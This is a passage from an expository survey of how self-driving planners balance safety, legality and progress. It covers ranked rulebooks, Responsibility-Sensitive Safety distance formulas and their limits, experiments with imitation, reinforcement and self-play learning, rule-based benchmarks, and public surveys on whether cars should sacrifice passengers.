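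This repair works only if the car correctly identifies a blockage. For the first half minute, a queue at a red light looks much like a row of parked cars, and a car that mistakes the queue for parked cars will pull out into the oncoming lane. The example is also deliberately minimal. A full rulebook would need to rank its rules against collisions above the blockage rule, or the car would have to get past even if that caused a collision.

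Another repair is to add thresholds to the rules. In the same example, the car violates the clearance rule only when it comes closer than a set distance, so it gains nothing by hanging back for extra room. A designer could similarly split delay into two rules, ranking delay beyond 60 seconds above legality and ordinary delay below it. The car would then follow the cyclist for 30 seconds but cross the line to pass the lorry. However, no single trajectory is long enough to show a delay of more than 60 seconds, so the planner would have to estimate the whole wait or count the seconds already spent waiting.

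The order of the rules can also depend on where the car is. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook for rules that hold everywhere, with regional additions for local law, and suggest learning details such as the minimum clearance from local driving data. They write that because the safety rules stay on top, the car can adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". That seems too strong, because minimum clearance is itself a safety margin. The ranking prevents the learned rule from overriding the rules above it, but it doesn't ensure that the learned clearance is safe. A car that learned from drivers who pass cyclists at 40 centimetres would do the same, and it would break no rule until it hit someone.

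Strict ranking has a harsher consequence when the rules are about blame. In another of their examples, a car can't stop for an object in its lane, and its only alternative is to swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding collisions that a third party caused, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. That may well be the better outcome here, but the same strict order would also make the car accept a serious crash that wasn't its fault to avoid a scratch that would be. A designer who doesn't want that has to rank some measure of harm above both rules.

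### Relaxing the lowest rules first

A rulebook only ranks trajectories. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the self-driving company Motional, describes a method for generating them. For any two rules, either one must outrank the other or they must rank equally. The program first looks for steering and acceleration commands that satisfy every rule and stay within the car's physical limits. If there are none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules, violating them as little as possible. If that fails too, it relaxes the second-lowest group instead, then the lowest two together, and so on up the list. Each small optimisation usually took under a hundredth of a second, though a whole trajectory needs many of them.

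The researchers tested the program on eight ranked rules, with clearance from pedestrians at the top and the minimum speed limit at the bottom. In one scene, the car had to pass between a moving vehicle and a parked one, and no trajectory satisfied every rule. Because the required clearance grows with speed, the program relaxed the minimum speed limit and slowed the car, which then passed without breaking any other rule.

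Another scene contained a moving vehicle and a parked vehicle with somebody getting out of it. The program again relaxed the minimum speed limit, and this time the car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. This was the correct result under the ranking Xiao and colleagues had written. They remark that it might not be desirable, and they relaxed lane keeping and comfort as well, after which the car went round the parked vehicle. By their own definition the second trajectory is worse, because it violates a higher-ranked rule. They therefore overruled their own ranking as soon as they saw its result, in a scene with only a handful of road users.

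The same program can also grade other trajectories. It searches for a better trajectory than the one proposed and fails the proposal if it finds any. This test is strict, because a trajectory fails even when the alternative is only slightly better, so Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass".

Here, too, the program still needs weights. When it relaxes several rules at once, it adds up their violations, giving larger weights to the higher-ranked rules. To compare two trajectories that break rules of equal rank, it converts every violation to a scale from 0 to 1 and compares each trajectory's worst score. In one example involving lane keeping and the speed limit, the program prefers a trajectory whose worst score is 0.35 to one whose worst score is 0.40. Whoever chose the scales for those two rules therefore also decided how much speeding is as bad as a given amount of drifting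 out of lane.

### Five rules and a safe distance

Ranked rules determine which option the car should prefer, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the Israeli company Mobileye, excludes options that are too dangerous. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) came to RSS by considering how much driving it would take to show that a car is safe. By their figures, human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they suppose that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again, so they wanted a proof instead.

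No one can prove that a car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the vehicles around it close in. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It starts from five rules that a driving instructor might give: don't hit the car in front; don't cut in recklessly; treat right of way as something other drivers give you, and don't take it by force; be careful where you can't see far; and if you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

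The mathematics turns each of these into conditions that a computer can check. For the first rule, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to react and may even be speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, perhaps less hard. The distance it needs is the distance it covers before it stops, minus the distance the front car covers before it stops:

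d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the reaction time. The rear car's strongest acceleration during that time is a, the weakest braking it will apply afterwards is b, and the front car's hardest braking is B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the safe distance to about 24 metres.

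| Assumptions, both cars at 20 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 43 m |
| As above, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car could stop dead | 68 m |
| Reaction time 0.3 s, acceleration 2 m/s², rear braking 4 m/s², front braking 8 m/s² | 34 m |

The values in the last row are an example that Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, takes from earlier research on car-following. The proof gives no reason to prefer one row over another. With cars five metres long, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at a gap of 43 metres and about 2,500 at a gap of 24 metres. So somebody still has to trade caution against traffic flow, by choosing b and B rather than the weights in a formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the values, because each value amounts to a ruling on what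 a driver may assume about other people.

A wrong value can cause a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps the 24-metre gap, but the front car has very good tyres and brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. The front car then stops 5 metres sooner than the formula allowed for, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 28 km/h.

### From a distance to a proof

To prove that a whole journey will be free of rear-end collisions, RSS needs a "proper response" as well as a safe distance. Once the gap stops being safe, the car may carry on for at most the reaction time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof goes through the journey in steps. While the gap is safe, there is no collision. When it stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the response to work, so there is no collision during the response either. Afterwards the gap is safe again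 or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies to the next step, however long the journey.

The car can do this calculation separately for each vehicle around it and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because the rules were chosen not to conflict. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to brake for one vehicle and accelerate for another.

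Similar formulas cover other situations. One sets a safe sideways distance for cars that are side by side, and a situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. When two cars meet head-on, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder.

The head-on formula would let the car cross the line to pass the cyclist without enough room to finish the pass. Suppose the car drives at 30 km/h on the wrong side and brakes at 6 m/s² if it has to, while an oncoming van travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same reaction time and acceleration as before, the safe distance is about 50 metres, but completing the pass needs about 135 metres of empty road. The formula alone would therefore let the car pull out about 80 metres short of the room it needs, because the proof relies on the van braking as well. If both complied, they would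 stop without crashing, but they would be facing each other beside the cyclist. Other parts of RSS or traffic law may forbid the manoeuvre.

As Hasuo describes it, each RSS rule pairs a condition that the car can check now with a response that keeps it safe later, and each pair needs its own proof for its type of scene. He regards the proofs as long-term assets because they remain valid for decades. But there are a great many types of scene, and a car will sometimes face situations that no rule covers.

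His answer is to use RSS as a safety layer. A complex planner, which may include neural networks that nobody can fully analyse, does most of the driving. A switch monitors the RSS conditions and, when they are about to fail, hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on the same design and has the switch return control to the complex planner once the condition holds by a margin. Only the switch and the simple controller need a proof, so the developer can retrain the planner without redoing the proof. The safety layer does not check the planner in scenes that no rule covers.

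The early proofs were done by hand, so they could contain mistakes. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the lengthwise part of RSS by computer, using KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical processes. In their model, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and the rear car must brake when it isn't. The proof for two cars travelling in the same direction relies on a condition that stays true throughout: if both cars braked now, the rear one at its weakest and the front one at its hardest, the rear car would stop behind the front car.

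Because this proof covers every permitted choice, it also covers any controller that makes only those choices. Strauss and Mitsch prove that specific controllers do this, and translate them into Python with a tool that preserves the proof. They also generate monitors, small formulas that compare the cars' measured motion with the model. If a car brakes harder than the model allows, the monitor shows that the proof no longer applies. The monitor can't prevent the consequences, but engineers can use it to identify which of their assumptions failed.

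RSS guarantees that a car following a proved rule will not have the kind of collision the rule covers, provided that everyone else stays within the assumed limits, the brakes perform as the designers assumed, and the sensors measure positions and speeds correctly. If all road users followed the rules in every scene covered, there would be no collisions in those scenes. The guarantee doesn't cover comfort or progress, and it doesn't help the car choose between following the cyclist and passing when both are safe.

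Hasuo also concludes that a vehicle that respects the five rules is not responsible for a crash. This proposal about liability is attractive to manufacturers, but a theorem about braking distances doesn't bind a court.

A car can also avoid blame and still contribute to harm. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations, which separates what a car will do from what it can do and what it ought to do. RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving but permits it to drive assertively, so that it doesn't get stuck in traffic. They report that the rules as formalised allow a car to facilitate an accident, which they call clearly undesirable, and conclude that RSS needs further work.

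### Ice, hills and unknown brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the physics in the most detail. It is friendly criticism, since Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, and Intel paid for the research as part of a project to test and improve RSS.

Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula misses some collisions. It compares where the two cars come to rest, assuming that this is when they are closest. That assumption fails if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the front car brakes at up to 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², with the same reaction time and acceleration as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car's stopping point is well short of the front car's. But the rear car closes in while it is still reacting, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres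 to avoid hitting the front car before they stop. They add a term to the formula to cover such cases.

This doesn't refute the theorem, because the original proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial. Computer checking would not have exposed the problem, since Strauss and Mitsch's model starts from the same assumption. The danger is that an engineer might apply the formula without checking that the assumption holds.

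They worry more that nobody knows the right numbers to put in. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, which varies from patch to patch. On a downhill slope, the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forwards. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. If a wet road allows 4.9 m/s² of braking on the flat, a 10% downhill gradient cuts that to about 3.9 m/s². In the 20 m/s example, with the front car still braking at 8 m/s², the safe distance grows from about 33 metres to about 45.

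It is even harder to know how sharply the front car can brake. Its owner may have fitted better tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg matters in a panic stop. The car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for example if the one in front brakes where traffic has cleared the snow while the one behind, slightly to the side, is on ice.

Koopman and colleagues computed the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for a range of braking abilities. It was 1.4 metres when the rear car had strong brakes and the front car had weak ones, around 40 metres when both had fairly good grip, and 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and there was no limit on how fast the front car might stop. A proof that relies on 40 metres therefore fails on ice. To make the proof hold in every case, a designer would have to use a distance near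 727 metres everywhere, and people would not accept a gap that long on a dry road.

Even 727 metres is not a true upper limit, because the formula for following distance assumes that cars don't slide backwards, which they do on icy hills. In one example, two cars drive down into an icy valley with a large gap between them. The front car slides through the bottom, part of the way up the other side, and then backwards into the car behind.

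Their remedy is to divide the operational design domain into small pieces, called micro-ODDs, and prove safety separately in each. One piece might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another any hill that may have ice on it. Within each piece, the worst case is either mild enough for the car to drive normally or severe enough to justify crawling. The car switches between pieces as conditions change, and it can switch on indirect evidence of a hazard. Near freezing, it would treat a bridge as icy before detecting any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, it would slow right down, because a child may follow.

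Koopman and colleagues admit that this might look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere. To some extent it does. The proof within each piece is as solid as before, but the car can only judge which piece it is in with some probability, so the guarantee for a whole drive is only as good as that judgement. The benefit is that the car can keep a short gap on a dry road and a long one on ice, without a claim that one number covers both. They left the full mathematics of switching between pieces to later work.

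Mobileye's original proposal allows the parameters to vary with road conditions. They can differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and also between human drivers and machines, since a computer usually reacts faster. This answers the complaint that one setting can't suit all weather, but it leaves open how the car can tell, before it brakes, how much grip it will have on the road ahead.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object, so that the car misses one only if both fail. This redundancy is meant to make testing feasible. If each system misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, and the misses are truly independent, both will miss it together about once in a billion hours. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. Both estimates depend on that independence.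 Thick fog, or a kind of object that neither system has learned to recognise, could defeat both at once, and the rate of joint misses would then be much closer to once in 30,000 hours.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. Hasuo singles out the work on this standard as the most notable of the efforts that drew on RSS. The standard doesn't prescribe the numbers, so a developer can follow it and still have to decide between a gap of 43 metres and one of 24.

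## Experiments on drivers trained by imitation and by trial and error

Weights, ranked rules and safe distances all require someone to specify numbers. Many developers instead train a network on recorded human driving (imitation learning), by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), or both. The training data and the reward then determine how much delay an extra metre of clearance justifies, and researchers have to test the trained network to find out what it learned.

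### Copying human drivers

In the simplest kind of imitation, called behavioural cloning, a program adjusts the network to make the human drivers' recorded actions more probable. If 70 of 100 recorded drivers followed the cyclist and 30 crossed the solid line, the network learns roughly those proportions. A car that takes the most probable action then always follows, while one that picks at random in those proportions crosses the line 30% of the time. A network that can output only one averaged steering angle may do worse than either group of drivers by pulling out halfway. The balance between delay and legality therefore depends on whose driving the company recorded and how the software turns probabilities into an action.

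Cloning has two well-known faults. The first is that small errors compound, so a network can match human drivers almost perfectly at each recorded moment and still drive badly. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the cyclist, it reaches a position that careful human drivers were seldom in, so the network has few examples of how to recover and is more likely to err again. In an invented example, a car makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions. Over a one-minute drive, it makes 0.06 bad decisions on average if it recovers from each error at once, but about 18 if every decision after the first error is also bad. In the second case, a two-minute drive has nearly four times as many bad decisions.

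The usual remedy is to let the network drive during training. In a method called DAgger, the network drives and a teacher supplies the right action for each situation the network gets into.

The other fault is that dangerous moments are rare in the data. A fleet may record thousands of cyclists riding along and none falling off. In cloning, a steering error beside a cyclist also counts about as much as the same error on an empty road, so the network doesn't learn which mistakes matter.

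### Waymo's early test of imitation with a reward

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested a combination of imitation and trial and error at Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Training maximised the expected reward plus λ times the log-probability of the human driver's actions, where λ is a weight the researchers chose. The human examples matter most where they are plentiful, and the reward matters more in unfamiliar situations.

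The reward penalised the car only for getting too close to other vehicles or the road edge. The car lost one point for each metre by which its gap to another vehicle fell below 1 metre, so it lost 0.6 points for a gap of 0.4 metres. It lost points in the same way for coming within a metre of the road edge, up to a limit of two points. The reward had no term for comfort, progress or solid lines. The car would therefore lose no points for crossing the centre line to pass the cyclist, and would avoid doing so only to the extent that the recorded drivers did.

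To find hard scenes, the team trained a classifier to predict where one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash. They measured how often each trained driver failed, meaning it hit something or left the road. On the hardest scenes, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to 38% fewer failures than imitation alone and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. Imitation alone performed well in easier scenes, which were well represented in the human data. The driver trained only on rewards swerved more and accelerated abruptly, and nothing in its reward discouraged either.

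All other road users in the test repeated their recorded movements, so if the trained car braked earlier than the original driver had, the car behind would not react. Lu and colleagues used short segments and relied on imitation to keep the car near the recorded path. Their test therefore provides little evidence about a driver whose best choice differs greatly from what the human did.

### One reward term against many

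*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards in the CARLA simulator, one with many terms to guide the learner and one that was much simpler. The complicated reward came from an earlier driver called Roach and gives points for matching the speed, position and direction that handwritten driving rules calculate.

The simple reward at each moment is

r = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

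Progress is the percentage of the route the car has just covered. Each p is 1 if the car complies with a rule such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it does not. A collision ends the run, so the car can earn no more points, and T subtracts a further point for a collision or a red-light violation.

The team trained each driver five times with each of two batch sizes. Batch size is the number of simulated moments used for each adjustment to the network, and large batches make it practical to run many simulators at once. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction.

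| Reward | Driving score, batch of 256 | Driving score, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, mainly progress | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the Roach reward produced a driver that stayed still on many routes. A stationary car scored well on position and direction and lost points only for speed. By the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

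Even with the smaller batch, some cars learned to wait at green lights. The reward gave them points for standing still at a red light, and CARLA's lights stay red for long periods, so a car could earn more points by sitting through the short green phase. Most of these cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached one.

The simple reward removes that loophole because a route contains only 100 points of progress, but its crash penalty is still lenient. A car that crashes halfway scores about 49, while a car that never moves scores 0, so this reward fails the same parked-car check as most of the older ones. A stuck car with half its route left would risk one point to gain 50. If it would otherwise stay stuck for good, it would do better on average to attempt a move that failed 98 times in 100. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small so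 that a beginner is not punished for starting to drive.

They then trained a driver with the simple reward on 300 million simulated moments instead of 10 million, with a larger batch. Its driving score rose from 31 to 64, which was 42 points higher than their reproduction of Roach. PDM-Lite, a planner with handwritten rules, scored 73, but it receives information from the simulator about which staged hazard is coming, which no real car could have.

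### Cars that learn from copies of themselves

In self-play, many copies of one driver share a simulated road and learn together. As the copies improve, each one faces more skilled drivers, so nobody has to design harder training scenarios. The best-known result is GIGAFLOW, which researchers at Apple published in 2025. Its drivers covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road), according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*.

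That is 40 times the distance between crashes estimated earlier for sober teenagers, but the two figures are not comparable, because GIGAFLOW's comes from a self-play test in which the surrounding traffic had learned to drive the same way. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that all the maps were synthetic and that all the vehicles had the same physical behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW with several changes to the training and did not reach its performance.

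Copies can also settle on habits that human drivers don't share. Suppose they all learn that an oncoming vehicle moves towards the kerb whenever somebody is passing a cyclist. Among copies, a driver can then pull out to pass when an oncoming van is quite close and never crash, but a human van driver may stay in the middle of the lane. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers in the real world. It adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. This brings back human data, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give human likeness against the rest of the reward.

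To run fast enough, the simulator also gives each simulated driver exact positions and speeds, but *Pictura* (2026) points out that a car's sensors can supply little or none of this information. It instead draws a simple, unrealistic view of boxes and lane lines from the driver's position. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains on images from the driver's viewpoint, and replaces trial and error with a form of DAgger because large networks would otherwise need too much experience. These inputs are closer to a camera image, but a drawing of boxes doesn't include the effects of glare, rain or dirty lenses.

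### Keeping an order of priority during training

The ranked rules of the previous section can also guide reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) ranked safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each possible action, their network predicts a range of possible future rewards on each of these five objectives separately. The program discards the actions that are clearly worse on safety, then those among the rest that are clearly worse on risk, and so on down the list. It then picks at random from the remaining actions. Because the predictions are noisy, the program treats differences within a set tolerance as ties.

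The team tested the method on simulated intersections without traffic lights and compared it with a similar network trained on a weighted sum. Each figure below is an average of three training runs.

| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked | Successful crossings, weighted sum | Successful crossings, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.8% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
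| 75% | 47.2% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 53.8% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |

The ranked version did better at every traffic density and varied less between runs. Even so, it crashed in more than a third of crossings in the heaviest traffic, so the experiment only compares training methods, using drivers too unsafe for real roads.

The benefit of ranking depended heavily on the tolerance. Ranking removed the weights between objectives, but the researchers had to choose the tolerance instead, and that choice mattered about as much. The table shows results for a tolerance of 0.2. At 0.4, the ranked driver's success rate in the heaviest traffic fell to 45.5%, below the 49.8% of a weighted-sum driver with the same number of output branches.

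The experiment also compared drivers that used the ranking throughout training with drivers that used it only to choose actions. Using it in training raised the success rate in the two heavier traffic settings, mostly because fewer cars failed to finish. But it also raised the collision rate from 13.6% to 17.5% in the lightest traffic, from 27.7% to 31.4% in the middle setting and from 33.5% to 35.3% in the heaviest. The rise in the heaviest traffic is small compared with the spread between runs, but the other two rises are about as large as that spread or larger. Training a driver with safety ranked first therefore does not necessarily make it crash less.

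### Preferences that can change during a trip

A developer can also train one network to drive in many styles and choose the style later. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes such a network for a simulated lorry on a three-lane motorway. The network receives information about the surrounding traffic, along with the weights for safety, time and energy. Because it was trained with many sets of weights, an operator can change them without retraining it.

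The reward is measured in euros and combines income for arriving, the cost of a collision, the driver's pay per second and the price of electricity. Equal weights would therefore give the real total, while unequal weights count some euros as worth more than others. On an empty road, the learned speeds and costs were close to those calculated by hand, which gave a cheapest speed of 24 metres per second (87 km/h) and a cost of €3.68 for three kilometres. When the weights gave extreme preference to saving energy, the lorry drove so slowly that it ran out of time before arriving.

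The researchers tried 500 settings of the weights, with five trips for each, and kept only settings that produced no collisions. Five trips are too few to establish safety, because a driver that crashed on 45% of its trips would still have a 5% chance of completing five without a crash. A separate filter blocks lane changes when the gaps are too small. In another comparison, removing this filter left fewer collision-free settings with the best trade-offs. Such a limit is more important when an operator can turn down the weight on safety.

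In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) let the passenger choose between fast and comfortable driving, or ask the car to stop. For the comfortable mode, they halved the rewards for speed and for keeping a typical human following distance, and added a penalty for jerky motion. In 25 simulated runs of each mode, the average speed was nearly the same, 4.5 metres per second in fast mode and 4.4 in comfortable mode, but the average time gap to the vehicle in front rose from 3.0 to 6.4 seconds. Traffic and signals limited the speed in both modes, so halving the reward for speed mainly lengthened the gap. There were no collisions in either mode, though the car could not change lanes on the simulated road.

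Training these drivers to stop at red lights took two attempts. The first reward penalised a car that failed to brake within a set distance of the light. The car stopped too early when this distance was long, and learned to avoid the penalty while breaking the rule when it was short. The researchers then placed an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, so the driver could treat a red light like any other stopped vehicle.

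### Learning from people's judgements

Recorded driving shows only what people did. People can also rate trajectories that nobody drove, and a developer can train a network to prefer the highly rated ones. Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving includes these ratings, so a developer can give a planner credit for a good alternative to what the recorded driver did.

People do not always agree on which trajectory is better, however. Chang and colleagues ran a test on a public dataset of 92 driving scenes, in which people had compared pairs of possible trajectories. They sorted their 19 driving rules into seven groups and ranked the groups, with the rules most critical to safety at the top. This ranking, made without using the data, matched the human preference in 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a standard statistical model, reached 82.3% after training on such comparisons. The typical individual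 agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time, so there was little room for any method to do better.

The test left out progress and comfort because of limits in the dataset. It therefore supports the ranking of the safety and road rules against one another, but provides no evidence on how much delay people would accept for more clearance.

The ranking that best matched people's judgements also varied by scene. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the default ranking favoured changing lanes to gain room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the lack of room. Using a separate ranking for each scene raised agreement to 86%. However, Chang and colleagues appear to have chosen those rankings using the same judgements they then used to score them, so the figure probably overstates how well the rankings would do in new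 scenes.

### What ranked rules reveal about two planners

These rules are part of ScenicRules, a benchmark for testing planners. It has 200 ordinary traffic scenes and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from California collision reports. For each scene, a search program varies details such as speeds and distances over 30 runs to find cases where the planner breaks a rule.

Chang and colleagues tested a driver trained by reinforcement learning and a simple rule-based planner that follows a given path. The severity score in the table runs from 0, when the car breaks no rule, to 1, when it breaks all of them.

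| Scenes | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, trained | Average severity, rule-based | Average severity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

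The rule-based planner did better in ordinary traffic. In the near-accidents, both planners broke some rule in almost every run, but the trained driver's violations were at most about half as severe. Counting the runs with violations, without measuring severity, would have missed most of that difference. The program was searching for failures and counted even minor violations, so the percentages are not failure rates for normal driving. Both planners are also basic, so the result does not show that trained drivers in general handle emergencies better.

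The ranking matters in a scene where the car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns across its path. In one run, the car fails to yield and hits the other vehicle, breaking the rules on collision, clearance and time to collision. In another, it swerves off the drivable area, breaking the rules on road area, correct side and lane keeping. Both runs break three rules, but a ranking with collisions at the top rates the crash as much worse than the swerve.

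### Does more data make weights unnecessary?

Tesla's AI chief found human values hard to codify. The published experiments give limited support to the idea that a large enough network will instead learn them from enough human driving.

More data did not always help, even with imitation. Lu and colleagues had 6.4 million training segments, but all their methods did best when trained on about 400,000 of the hardest ones. With only the hardest 40,000, imitation became much worse, while imitation combined with a reward held up. Someone therefore had to choose the proportion of dangerous scenes in the training data. Like a weight, that choice affects how the driver balances danger against progress, but it is harder to see.

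The CaRL experiments show that scale can help reinforcement learning a great deal. But the extra experience improved the driver's score under a reward that people had written, and it could not correct the crash penalty in that reward. With the Roach reward, the larger batch made the driver worse, because training settled more firmly on a bad way to collect points.

So scale seems to make a driver better at meeting its training objective, without settling what that objective should be. Jaeger and colleagues used a small network, and the Waymo experiment is from 2022, so neither tests networks of the size that companies now use. A much larger imitator might need fewer explicit numbers. But Waymo, which has far more driving data than any of these researchers, still checks its network's trajectories against separate limits.

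### What a simulator score leaves out

A planner's score depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, the CaRL driver scored 91.3 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. It beat the best earlier learned planner by 1.7 points in recorded traffic and by 7.9 points in reactive traffic, although neither planner had changed. Reactive traffic is not necessarily realistic either. In many simulators, the other vehicles follow a short formula for keeping their distance, which leaves out human behavior such as getting impatient behind a cyclist or waving the driverless car through.

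The CaRL driver also received perfect information about its surroundings, so its scores measure planning alone. They don't show how well it would drive if it made perception errors, such as misidentifying a cyclist.

The scores combine competing factors, often with weights. Chang and colleagues note that nuPlan and several other benchmarks merge collisions, clearance, progress and comfort into one number. CARLA's driving score multiplies its factors instead of adding them, but it also reduces them to one number. A car that completes 64% of a route without a fault scores 64, and so does a car that completes the whole route with infractions that reduce its score by 36%.

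Even the severity score in ScenicRules is a weighted sum. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, so four rules in strict order have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Within one run, breaking the top rule adds more to the score than breaking the other three together, but this ordering can be lost when scores are averaged over several runs. If the top rule forbids hitting pedestrians, a planner that hits one in half its runs and breaks no other rule averages 4, the same as a planner that never hits a pedestrian but breaks only the second rule in every run.

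## Surveys on who should bear the risk

The people who choose a car's weights, rank its rules or select its training data also decide how it divides risk between its passengers and everyone else. Researchers have surveyed the public about this since at least 2015. The best-known surveys cover crashes in which someone is certain to die, while some later ones cover the small risks of ordinary traffic.

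### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which the journal Science published in 2016, reports six online surveys. About 1,900 Americans took part, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. They imagined a driverless car that was about to run over pedestrians and could save them only by killing its own passenger.

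In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people saved.

Fewer people wanted to own a car that minimised deaths. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

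Most participants opposed a law that would force everyone to accept the same algorithm. In the last survey, their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring self-sacrifice might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to cars that are safer overall.

That conclusion relies heavily on what people said about a product that nobody could buy in 2015. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. Participants were most reluctant when they pictured relatives in the car, yet *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that most cars carry only one person. The question about buying also fits today's driverless taxis poorly, since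 passengers choose whether to ride but not which algorithm the car uses.

The preference for saving more people is better supported, because it also appears when people act instead of answering questions. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants drove a virtual car towards unavoidable collisions and generally spared as many people as they could.

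### The Moral Machine

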